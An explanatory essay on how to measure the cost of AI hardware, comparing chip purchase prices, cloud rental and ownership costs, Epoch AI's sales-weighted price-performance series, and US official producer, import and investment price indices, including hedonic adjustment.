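# How to measure the cost of AI hardware for forecasting and compute governance

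## What AI compute costs and where a price can be observed

AI compute is the computing work used to train and run AI systems, and by extension the hardware that does it. It is an AI company's largest expense. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading companies for which a breakdown exists. Forecasters need a price for compute to estimate how much of it future budgets will buy. Lawmakers have needed one too, because some proposed AI rules apply only to developers whose computing costs exceed a set dollar amount. Compute has several prices, and they do not always move in the same direction.

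AI hardware here means accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A chip's specification sheet gives its peak speed, the rate it would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy all the time. As a rough rule, halving the precision of the numbers a chip computes with doubles its peak speed.

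Real workloads run below a chip's peak speed because the chip often has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. At 40 percent utilization, a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second does 400 trillion per second, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At 20 percent, the same job takes twice as many chip-hours and costs twice as much at the same hourly price. Peak speed and useful output can also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of AI hardware to run software agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

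### One chip, from the factory to the rented hour

Nvidia designs chips and sends the designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC joins processor and memory in one package. Nvidia sells the finished chip to a server maker, usually abroad, which builds it into a server and sells the server to a data center owner such as Microsoft. The owner installs the server, supplies power and cooling, and uses the server or rents it out.

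Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives hypothetical round figures for this route. Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 to manufacture a chip. The server maker pays Nvidia $40,000 for it. The data center owner pays the server maker $50,000 for the same chip, now inside a server. All three figures are correct prices for the chip, though the highest is five times the lowest.

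The figures are illustrative (a later example in the same report has Nvidia paying $20,000 and charging $50,000), but they are not far from what is known about a real chip. The B200, a recent Nvidia accelerator, costs about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Packaging accounts for $1,100 of that, failed packages for about $1,000, and the processor for $900. Reported selling prices run from $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin of around 80 percent on the chip, compared with 75 percent for the hypothetical one.

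That production cost is an estimate, because suppliers do not publish what they charge Nvidia for memory and packaging. Epoch AI assigned each unknown a plausible range, then repeatedly drew a value from each range and added the values up. The total excludes research and development, software and networking, and Nvidia earns most of its revenue on this generation from larger assemblies, probably at lower margins. The 80 percent figure therefore likely overstates the share of revenue Nvidia keeps.

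Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centers, and for years no outside customer could buy one. Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners as the cost of these chips, and warns that this is less than an outside buyer would pay. Google recently began selling its TPUs to outside customers, which should eventually produce a market price.

AI servers need a data center to run in, which adds to their capital cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and $14 billion covers everything else, including the building, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labor and land. Each dollar of hardware therefore requires about 47 cents of other capital spending. At that ratio,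 the $50,000 server share of the hypothetical chip would require about $23,000 more, not counting the network that links the servers.

The final customer owns no hardware and pays a cloud provider by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one accelerator for one hour. The rate depends on whether the customer rents on demand, takes spare capacity on a spot market where the price moves with demand, or signs a contract for months or years.

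Each point on the route has its own term:

| Term | Meaning | The hypothetical chip |
|---|---|---|
| Producer price | What a producer receives for its output, before transport, trade margins and taxes on the sale | $10,000 for the contractors, $40,000 for Nvidia, $50,000 for the server maker |
| Purchase price | What the first buyer pays the chip's seller for the accelerator alone | $40,000 |
| Delivered price | What the user pays for working hardware at its own site, including server, networking, freight and duties | $50,000 plus networking, freight and duties |
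| Rental price | What a customer pays a cloud provider per GPU-hour | No figure in the example |
| Ownership cost | The delivered price spread over the hardware's life, plus capital, power and facility costs, per GPU-hour | About $1.43 an hour for the server share alone, over four years without an idle hour |

### Producer's and purchaser's prices

The first row of the table has three entries because every firm on the route is a producer to its customer and a purchaser to its supplier. National accountants, the statisticians who compile GDP, therefore tie each price to a transaction and state whether they mean the producer's or the purchaser's price. The draft 2025 edition of their common manual, the United Nations' System of National Accounts, defines the producer's price as the amount the producer is due for one unit, excluding value added tax and any transport it bills separately. The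 purchaser's price is the amount the buyer pays to take delivery of that unit at the time and place it requires, excluding any tax it can reclaim.

The producer's price is what the seller charges at the factory gate, and the purchaser's price is what the buyer spends in total to have the goods delivered. The purchaser's price therefore also includes freight, any wholesaler's or retailer's margin, and any value added tax that the buyer cannot reclaim. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Glossary* defines purchasers' prices more briefly, as producers' prices plus domestic transportation costs and trade margins.

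The term "producer price" is not used consistently. The United Nations also defines a basic price, which excludes all taxes on the product and adds any subsidy, so that it measures what the producer keeps. The UN notes that some official "producer price" indices really record basic prices. US statistics use the term both ways. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Indexes*, a price is the net revenue that the producing establishment receives. It excludes excise taxes and tariffs, and includes transport only if the producer makes the delivery itself. *Personal Consumption Expenditures and Producers' Durable Equipment* explains that producers' prices in the national accounts include excise taxes.

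The measured cost of an imported server depends on whether the price includes tariffs. If a 10 percent duty is added to the price of a $50,000 server, the data center owner pays $55,000 and the server maker still receives $50,000. A measure of what sellers earn would show no change, even though the cost of building a data center had gone up.

### Who can see the price

Most of these transactions are private, and some are missing from official records. When Nvidia sells a chip made in Taiwan to a server maker in Mexico for $40,000, the chip does not cross the US border, so the sale does not appear in US customs documents. The Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed this to Epoch AI. US customs first records the chip when it arrives inside a $50,000 server. The national accounts then add $50,000 of domestic investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the net effect on GDP is zero, even though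 Nvidia created $30,000 of the value in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that gaps of this kind have recently lowered measured US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The chip's $40,000 price also appears in no public trade record.

A price index can show that a price rose 10 percent, but not what anyone paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects actual transaction prices from firms in confidence and publishes only indexes, according to its *Producer Price Indexes Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

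Analysts therefore reconstruct chip prices from press reports, executives' remarks and the value of large orders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, defines a chip's price as what the final customer pays for it, excluding the rest of the server. But on the route above, the final customer buys whole servers, so analysts have to estimate how much of the invoice was for the accelerator. Estimates differ even for the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI gives a release price of $34,000 in one place and a 2023 price of $30,000 in another. Rental prices are easier to observe, at least in part, because cloud providers post their on-demand rates, but the rates large customers pay under long contracts are mostly private.

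### Three questions a price can answer

Even if all of these prices were public, the relevant cost would depend on the question. An economist may ask what silicon, memory, electricity and engineers' time compute uses up that could have gone to something else. A company with a model to train asks what it must pay today. A forecaster asks how much compute a given budget will buy some years from now.

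A chip's price can change even when the resources used to make it don't. Suppose Nvidia cuts the price of the hypothetical chip from $40,000 to $25,000 while its contractors still charge $10,000. If the server maker's dollar markup stays the same, the data center owner's bill falls from $50,000 to $35,000, though the chip takes the same resources to make. The price can also rise without any increase in resources used. Leaders at most of the major AI companies have said that they want more chips than they can get, and such strong demand lets a seller raise its price.

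Part of Nvidia's $30,000 pays for the chip's design and the software that runs on it, so the sum is not all profit. Manufacturing cost alone does not fully answer the economist's question, because engineers' time is also a resource. But Nvidia spends much of that time before the first chip ships, so there is no obvious way to divide it among the chips.

If Nvidia releases a new chip that also sells for $40,000 but does twice the work, a company still pays the same for one chip, but the money buys twice as much computing. Even an accurate price per chip doesn't show this change, so the forecaster needs a price per unit of computing.

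### Inflation, and chips that keep getting faster

Old prices need two adjustments before they show a usable trend, and one is for inflation. A nominal price is the number of dollars paid at the time, and a real, or inflation-adjusted, price restates it in the dollars of a single year. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 cost $30,000 in early 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a nominal fall of 13 percent. In 2025 dollars the 2023 price was about $32,500, so the real fall was 20 percent.

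Across all the accelerators sold from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year in real terms and 45 percent in nominal terms. Either rate works if the budget is in the same kind of dollars, but applying the real rate to a budget in future nominal dollars overstates the computing it buys. Over five years, the overstatement reaches about 15 percent, because the real rate compounds to a factor of 7.3 and the nominal rate to 6.4.

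The other adjustment, for quality, is far larger. Nvidia's flagship chip of 2016, the P100, cost $5,700 at release, and the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 also performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 does the work of about a hundred P100s. Although the price of a flagship chip rose over those six years, the price of a fixed amount of computation fell 94 percent, which is the more relevant change for a buyer who wants computation rather than chips.

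The simplest way to adjust for quality is to divide computing speed by hardware price, which gives price-performance. Statistical offices use more elaborate methods, which compare identical models over time or estimate what each feature is worth. Any such adjustment requires deciding what counts as quality, and peak speed is only one option.

Four measures of AI compute cost are common. Epoch AI uses chip purchase prices to track how much performance a dollar of hardware buys. US government statisticians use official price indices to remove price changes from GDP, and firms use them to adjust long-term contracts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI developers who rent their hardware use cloud rental prices to budget for training runs. Data center operators, and analysts such as Epoch AI who study their spending, use the full cost of ownership, which includes servers, networking,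 buildings and utilities.

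## The case for chip purchase prices

To measure how quickly computing gets cheaper over a decade, an analyst needs prices that cover the whole decade. Accelerator purchase prices are the best candidate. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* covers more than 180 accelerators and takes their release prices from news coverage and price archives. Some prices are missing, but older datasets of graphics cards add hundreds of models and go back to 2006.

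A purchase price also requires less guesswork than an hourly cost. Calculating an hourly cost means spreading a chip's price over its working life, which has to be estimated, while dividing the chip's speed by its price requires no such estimate. Epoch AI found that leading chip designs were still used to train frontier models for 2.3 to 4.5 years after release, depending on the design. A chip costs about half as much per hour if its price is spread over 4.5 years instead of 2.3.

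Purchase prices should also vary less than rental prices, because a cloud provider with idle machines can cut its rates quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's price fell by only 13 percent between 2023 and 2025. However, some of the stability in Epoch AI's data comes from its method, which gives almost every other chip a single price for as long as it stays on sale.

### Epoch AI's formula

In 2026 Epoch AI published a quarterly series on how much performance the average dollar spent on accelerators bought from 2023 to 2025. It covers 24 chips: seven from Nvidia (the H100 and its update, the H200, count as one), seven from AMD, six Google TPUs, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese designer Cambricon.

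The calculation starts with the number of chips sold. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter but not how many chips it shipped. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by its price. Other designers disclose different things, so the method varies. For Trainium2, the estimate relies mainly on Amazon's statement that it had 1.4 million of the chips.

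Next comes performance. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. The product is the chip's total processing performance, or TPP. With one representative price per chip, the formula for a quarter is:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The first sum is the combined performance of all the chips sold in the quarter, and the second is the total amount spent on them, so a chip that buyers spend heavily on affects the result more than a rare one.

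Epoch AI converts spending into late-2025 dollars with the US consumer price index. That index doesn't measure chip prices, and the choice is debatable. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses it too, after what its editors describe as a long internal debate. They found no index for AI goods as a whole, and reasoned that consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. An older Epoch AI series used a producer price index for the data industry instead.

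### One quarter, worked through

The published table gives spending and performance per dollar for each major chip, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025. The GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

| Chip | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending × performance per dollar |
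|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| All others | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.33, so the average dollar spent on accelerators that quarter bought 2.33 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92. In absolute terms, performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second.

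The growth rate of 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, comes from an exponential curve fitted to all twelve quarters. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49 percent as the headline rate in November 2026.

No single year's growth was close to the average, though. Price-performance grew by about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in the following year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Blackwell chips made up 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 60 percent two quarters later and 79 percent by the end of 2025. By then the switch was mostly over, and average price-performance rose by less than 3 percent in the final quarter.

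Twelve quarters with one big jump are weak evidence for a long-run rate. The first and last quarters alone imply 40 percent a year, because the first lies well above the fitted curve. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the data, which shows how much the fit depends on particular quarters but can't show how the next generation of chips will affect the trend. Epoch AI recorded no sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, through the company's fiscal quarter ending in July 2026. Another flat stretch for Nvidia's chips would fit the pattern so far.

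The size of the Blackwell jump is disputed. In an analysis of chip exports to China, IFP, a US think tank, judged the best chips of the H100's generation highly competitive with Blackwell on price-performance. On Epoch AI's figures, an H100 would have had to sell for about $11,000 to match a GB300 on that measure. The disagreement probably comes from the price or the performance measure used, both of which are debatable.

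### Where the prices come from

Almost none of the prices in the formula is a list price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the evidence for each chip, and the quality varies a good deal:

| Chip | Estimated price per chip | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $10,000–15,000 (2022–2023) | Press and analyst reports |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | $27,000–35,000 (2023), $22,000–30,000 (2025) | Press and analyst reports, Nvidia's totals |
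| Nvidia H20 | $10,000–15,000 (2024) | Press reports |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | Rack prices, minus other components |
| Nvidia GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | GB200 price plus 10 to 20 percent |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | Press and analyst reports |
| Google TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | Production cost plus supplier's margin |
| Google TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | Production cost plus supplier's margin |
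| Amazon Trainium2 | About $4,000 | One research firm's estimate |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | $6,400 (2024), $8,500 (2025) | Revenue divided by units |

The H100's price is the best documented, but reports of it conflict. In March 2024, analysts generally put it between $25,000 and $40,000. Six months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia was selling the chip for $20,000 to $23,000 after price cuts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI calculated about $30,000 from Nvidia's revenue. The price-performance series starts at that figure, uses $28,000 for 2024 and ends close to Huang's average.

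Epoch AI takes buyers' total spending from Nvidia's accounts, so if its price for a chip is 10 percent too high, it infers too few chips and understates their performance per dollar by 9 percent.

Huang's unit counts allow a rough test of Epoch AI's prices. He said Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, alongside the 4 million from the older generation. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million and 4.3 million. If wrong prices explain the whole gap, Epoch AI has priced Blackwell too high and the H100 too low, and correcting both in the published table raises the trend from 49 to about 60 percent a year. This correction is probably too large, because Epoch AI may instead have assigned too much revenue to the older generation, and it prices all Blackwell chips as GB200s or GB300s although cheaper versions exist.

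Discounts are harder to check because large buyers negotiate in private. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 each for AMD's MI300X chips, the bottom of the range in the table. Cambricon's average price rose 26 percent in yuan between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Cambricon's dominant customer in 2024, widely thought to be ByteDance, had been getting a steep discount.

If every buyer always pays 15 percent less than the reported price, the series understates performance per dollar by the same proportion each quarter, so the growth rate is still correct. If discounts deepen over time, the series understates growth. For example, if the average buyer paid the reported price in early 2023 and 20 percent less by late 2025, with the change spread evenly over the period, true growth was about 62 percent a year. No public evidence suggests that discounts changed that much, but the series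 would not show it if they had, because it holds most chips' prices fixed.

### Older trends, from launch prices

Before quarterly sales estimates were available, researchers plotted each chip once, at its launch price. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each GPU's speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33 percent a year, well below the newer figure.

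Earlier studies of GPUs had found doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years, some of them based on very few chips. Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) later gave an estimate close to the 2022 result.

Launch-price series have their own measurement problems. The older Epoch AI series with the producer price index took the price of an Nvidia DGX server, which holds eight GPUs, and divided it by eight. For the A100, this gives about $25,000 at launch in 2020. Press reports from 2023 put the chip alone at around $10,000. Two trend lines that both use the price of an A100 can therefore start from very different values.

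Even with perfect prices, a launch series and a sales-weighted series would differ, because the first shows what the market offers and the second shows what buyers chose. The 470 GPUs include many gaming cards that no AI company would order by the thousand, and each counts as much as a data center chip. For the 26 models on the list that machine learning researchers commonly used, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI thought part of this faster growth came from laboratories moving to better GPUs, and advised against reading it as progress in hardware. A sales-weighted average is designed to include such moves.

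The two measures also differ in timing. The GB200 began shipping in late 2024 with nearly twice the H100's performance per dollar, and a launch series would record the full gain at once. The sales-weighted average didn't reach the GB200's level until the second quarter of 2025, because buyers were still buying billions of dollars' worth of older chips. The sales-weighted average keeps rising after a launch as orders shift to the new chip, while the launch series has no new data until the next release.

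Export rules can also lower average performance per dollar. Nvidia built the H20, a much slower version of the H100, to stay within US limits on sales to China, and it offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $3.4 billion on it in the third quarter of 2024. Without those purchases, the quarter's average would have been 8 percent higher. The H20 belongs in an average of what buyers got for their money, but a forecaster interested in chip technology would leave it out.

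Weighting is not the only possible reason for the gap between 33 and 49 percent. The two studies also cover different years and measure performance differently, and 32-bit speed misses gains from circuits built for lower precision. The newer measure can give a high rate even without weighting. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years. Two chips can't establish a trend, but the matching rate suggests that the choice of performance measure accounts for much of the gap.

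### Chips that are never sold

Google and Amazon sold none of their accelerators during the years the series covers, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay to procure them. For Google's TPUs, it has to estimate this price from production costs. Google designs the overall chip, while Broadcom does the detailed physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's gross margin, which it estimates at 50 to 65 percent of the price. At a 60 percent margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce costs Google $2,500. This method gives about $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the v7. One research firm puts the v7 at only $8,000, though two other reports are close to Epoch AI's figure.

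Small changes in these assumptions can have large effects. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the organization revised its view of which TPU models Google had bought and when. Its estimate of total TPU computing capacity rose 36 percent, while estimated spending rose less than 3 percent, so estimated capacity per dollar rose by about a third.

The larger objection is that the formula compares prices that cover different costs. Nvidia's prices include its profit and the cost of designing the chips. Google's and Amazon's include their suppliers' margins but not their own profit or their chip designers' salaries. This makes TPUs and Trainium look better by comparison. Epoch AI responds that it prices every chip at what the main owner of the computing power pays. That rule is consistent if the aim is to learn what owners get for their money, but it is less suitable for judging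 which company makes the better chip.

Differences in margin have a large effect on comparisons between single chips, and they account for most of the v6e's apparent lead over the GB300. The v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar. It costs Broadcom $1,600 to $1,900 to make, so at an 80 percent gross margin, roughly what Nvidia earns on the B200, it would sell for $8,000 to $9,500. That would double its price and cut its advantage to about 26 percent.

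The effect on the whole series is much smaller. Restricting the published table to Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300, which all carry Nvidia's margin, lowers the trend from 49 percent a year to 48. It also lowers performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 by 8 percent, from 2.33 to 2.13.

A harsher test is to keep every chip but double the price of Trainium2, the v6e and everything in the "all others" row, which includes the remaining TPUs. The last quarter's figure then falls by 17 percent, to 1.94, and the trend rises slightly, to 51 percent a year. Doubling is too much for the AMD and Huawei chips in that row, whose prices already include a designer's margin, but too little for Trainium2, which might sell for four times its $4,000 price at Nvidia's margin. Chips outside the five Nvidia lines took 31 percent of spending at the start of the series and 20 percent at the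 end, so their low prices raised the average throughout and had little effect on the trend.

That may not hold after 2025, because Google is buying far more TPUs. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up 65 percent in three months, and a TPU v7 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At $12,000, a v7 therefore scores about 5 on the scale where the H100 is 1. If a fifth of the spending in late 2025 had gone to v7s instead of GB300s, the average would have risen by 23 percent without any chip becoming faster or cheaper. Google would have gained from such a switch, but a forecaster who mistook the rise for technical progress would expect it to continue.

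Google's first outside sales of TPUs do not yet provide a price per chip. The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has ordered $21 billion worth of TPU racks from Broadcom, but that total covers complete racks, not just chips. Epoch AI plans to use the average price paid by all TPU customers once outside sales enter its data. If outside customers pay more than Google does, the recorded price of a TPU will then rise and measured price-performance will fall, even if Google still pays Broadcom the same amount.

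## The case for official producer and import price indices

Analysts have to infer what large buyers pay for chips, but government statisticians can ask the sellers. Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 44,000 prices from US businesses for its producer price index, a family of over 10,000 indexes that measure changes in the prices producers receive. It selects the businesses at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen, and selects individual products and terms of sale the same way. Because the bureau asks for actual prices, not list prices, a company that began giving its biggest customers 20 percent off should report the lower price, and the index would fall. Epoch AI's chip prices would not reflect that discount because they are mostly fixed.

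Official indices also suit contracts and laws. The bureau publishes its methods, announces its release dates in advance, and does not sell chips. It can revise a producer price index for only four months after publication. Epoch AI, by contrast, raised its estimate of TPU capacity per dollar by about a third in a single revision. Two companies that sign a ten-year supply contract can name one official series and both find the same number every month. A legislature that ties a dollar threshold to consumer prices relies on the same features.

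None of this helps if an index leaves out most AI hardware, and companies assemble much of that hardware outside the United States.

### What each index covers

The producer price index covers goods that firms produce in the United States and leaves out imports. It therefore excludes a GPU server that a contractor assembles in Mexico, even if an American company designed the chips. The series closest to AI hardware covers mainframes, medium-scale systems, and Unix and PC servers. The weights that combine products into broader industry indexes date from 2017, when AI servers were a much smaller business.

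Nvidia's chips might still be in the index. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* that in some industries the bureau also collects prices from companies that design goods in the United States and pay contractors abroad to make them. Nvidia is such a company, but the bureau keeps company reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the semiconductor index includes Nvidia's prices.

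The Mexican server belongs in the bureau's import price index. Computers and electronic products, a group that also includes televisions and communications equipment, make up about 18 percent of that index's weight, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *U.S. Import and Export Price Indexes* (2026). Like the producer index, the import index leaves out tariffs, because by convention it uses the price before duty.

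The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a third measure, the investment deflator for computers and peripheral equipment. A deflator is a price index that statisticians use to convert spending into a quantity of goods. This one covers equipment bought by private businesses in the United States, domestic or imported, so it should include most of the servers in American data centers, but it also includes ordinary office computers. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note.

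No official US index appears to cover accelerators on their own. The import series separate semiconductors from computers, but the price of a server imported with an accelerator inside includes the accelerator. The bureau's most detailed work on processors covers the microprocessors in desktops, notebooks and servers, and does not mention GPUs.

### How far the official series diverge from chip price-performance

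In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026), the price index for servers was 100 in February 2023 and 99.8 in December 2025. Epoch AI's trend of 45 percent annual growth in nominal performance per dollar implies that the cost of a unit of chip performance fell by about 65 percent over those 34 months.

The server series is also suspiciously flat, at exactly 99.761 in each of the eight months from October 2025 to May 2026. Perhaps no company in the sample changed a price in that time, or perhaps the bureau received few new reports, but the published numbers are not enough to tell which.

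The investment deflator, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026), rose 5 percent, from 102.7 in the first quarter of 2025 to 107.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Two-thirds of that increase came in the final quarter. Import prices rose faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index (End Use): Computers, Peripherals and Semiconductors* (2026) rose 11 percent in four months, from 55.0 in June 2026 to 61.1 in October.

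Even the import series differ from one another. Between February and April 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index (End Use): Computer Accessories* (2026) rose 12 percent. The bureau's *Import Price Index (NAICS): Computer and Peripheral Equipment Manufacturing* (2026), which sorts goods by the industry that makes them, rose 0.2 percent. The most likely explanation is that the two systems put circuit boards and memory modules in different categories. Anyone who writes an import index into a contract therefore has to choose the series carefully.

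The Bureau of Economic Analysis's computer deflator fell by an average of 14 percent a year from 1959 to 2017, and the server index fell by 18 percent a year from the end of 2004 to the end of 2009. But the server index rose 28 percent between December 2020 and July 2022. That was before the surge in spending on AI chips, so AI demand can't be the main reason the long decline stopped.

The choice of deflator strongly affects how much equipment American businesses appear to be buying. Spending on computers and peripherals was 73 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026). The bureau's *Real gross private domestic investment* (2026), which adjusts for a 5 percent price increase, shows that volume grew by 65 percent. If prices had instead fallen by 31 percent, the annual fall in the price of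 chip performance that Epoch AI's trend implies, volume would have grown by about 150 percent. That figure is too high for the whole category, which includes office computers and many server parts that improve more slowly than accelerators.

### Following one model or pricing its features

Part of the conflict comes from how statisticians handle new products. A matched-model index follows the price of the same model from one period to the next, so a change in quality isn't counted as a change in price. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what each product characteristic is worth, then removes the effect of changes in those characteristics on price.

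Suppose chip A sells for $10,000 this year. Next year its maker replaces it with chip B, which is twice as fast and costs $12,000. A regression on many other chips shows that buyers typically pay 60 percent more for twice the speed. Each method gives a different price change:

| Method | Calculation | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chip on sale | $12,000 ÷ $10,000 | +20% |
| Matched-model index | No chip is on sale in both years, so B enters without moving the index | 0% |
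| Hedonic index | B would have cost $16,000 this year, so $12,000 ÷ $16,000 | −25% |
| Price-performance | $6,000 ÷ $10,000 for chip A's amount of speed | −40% |

The matched-model result is no better if the maker keeps selling chip A for $10,000 alongside chip B, because the index follows A's price, which hasn't changed. The index would fall only if competition from B forced the maker to charge less for A.

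The hedonic index falls less than the cost of speed because buyers in the example pay only 60 percent more for twice the speed, while price-performance values it at twice the money. An official index can therefore fall more slowly than price-performance without being wrong.

The H100 shows how much a matched-model index could miss. Epoch AI estimates that the chip's price fell 13 percent between 2023 and 2025, and an index that followed only the H100 would show only that decline. But a buyer who switched to the GB300 paid about 63 percent less per unit of peak performance than an H100 buyer had paid in 2023.

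### The bureau's regression for microprocessors

The Bureau of Labor Statistics already prices some processors by their characteristics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) sets out the regression, which compares two periods:

log(price) = A + Δ × D + B₁ log(X₁) + B₂ log(X₂) + … + error

The X terms are the chip's characteristics, and each B shows how strongly price varies with one of them. D is 0 in the earlier period and 1 in the later one. Δ therefore measures how much the price of a chip with given characteristics changed between the two periods. Until 2024 the bureau calculated the quality-adjusted price change as e^Δ − 1. If Δ is −0.10, for example, prices fell by 9.5 percent.

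That calculation has a bias, because the regression averages the logarithms of prices and the index needs a change in dollar prices. The two averages move apart when prices become more scattered around the regression's predictions. Starting with the data for January 2024, the bureau corrects for this. It calculates e^error for every chip, takes the average for each period and calls it τ. The new formula is:

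price change = e^Δ × (τ₂ ÷ τ₁) − 1

Suppose that in the earlier period half the errors are +0.1 and half are −0.1, so τ₁ is 1.005. In the later period they are +0.3 and −0.3, so τ₂ is 1.045. The correction multiplies the price ratio by 1.04, which shrinks the fall from 9.5 percent to 5.9 percent. If the scatter is the same in both periods, the correction has no effect.

Statisticians could run a similar regression on accelerators, but the bureau uses hedonic methods for few producer prices. Atalay and colleagues find that it uses them for three narrow categories of producer prices (computers, microprocessors and broadband internet access) and for 36 of the 273 items in the consumer price index.

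The server index may be flat because of the characteristics chosen for hedonic adjustment. A regression adjusts only for the characteristics it includes, and one that described a server by its ordinary processor, memory and storage would miss most of what eight GPUs add. A complete absence of hedonic methods is not a convincing explanation, since computers are on the short list of products that receive hedonic adjustment.

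### How large the quality error might be

In a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper, Atalay and colleagues tried to measure how much quality improvement the producer-side indices miss. For 212 categories of household spending, they compared the official consumer price index from 1997 to 2023 with a producer-side index they built themselves. They built it from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' prices for American output and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' import prices, weighted by the domestic and imported shares of household purchases.

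For durable goods, prices on the producer side rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices. Across all goods and services, the gap was only 0.5 points. The gap was widest for electronics. Consumer prices for televisions, other video equipment, personal computers and telephones fell 9.4 to 15.4 percent a year. On the producer side, the declines ranged from 1.7 percent a year for televisions to 6 percent for personal computers.

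Atalay and colleagues attribute most of these gaps to quality improvements that the producer and import indices fail to capture. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared indices instead of examining the products. They acknowledge that consumer indices might exaggerate quality improvements, but earlier studies that used detailed data on product characteristics also found that producer indices understate price declines. Retailers' gross margins rose slightly over the period, so a squeeze on retailers does not appear to explain the gaps.

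Another possibility is that household gadgets got cheaper faster than business equipment. The researchers' results held when they compared only goods that sell mainly to consumers. That supports their conclusion about consumer electronics, but it provides little evidence about servers, which households don't buy.

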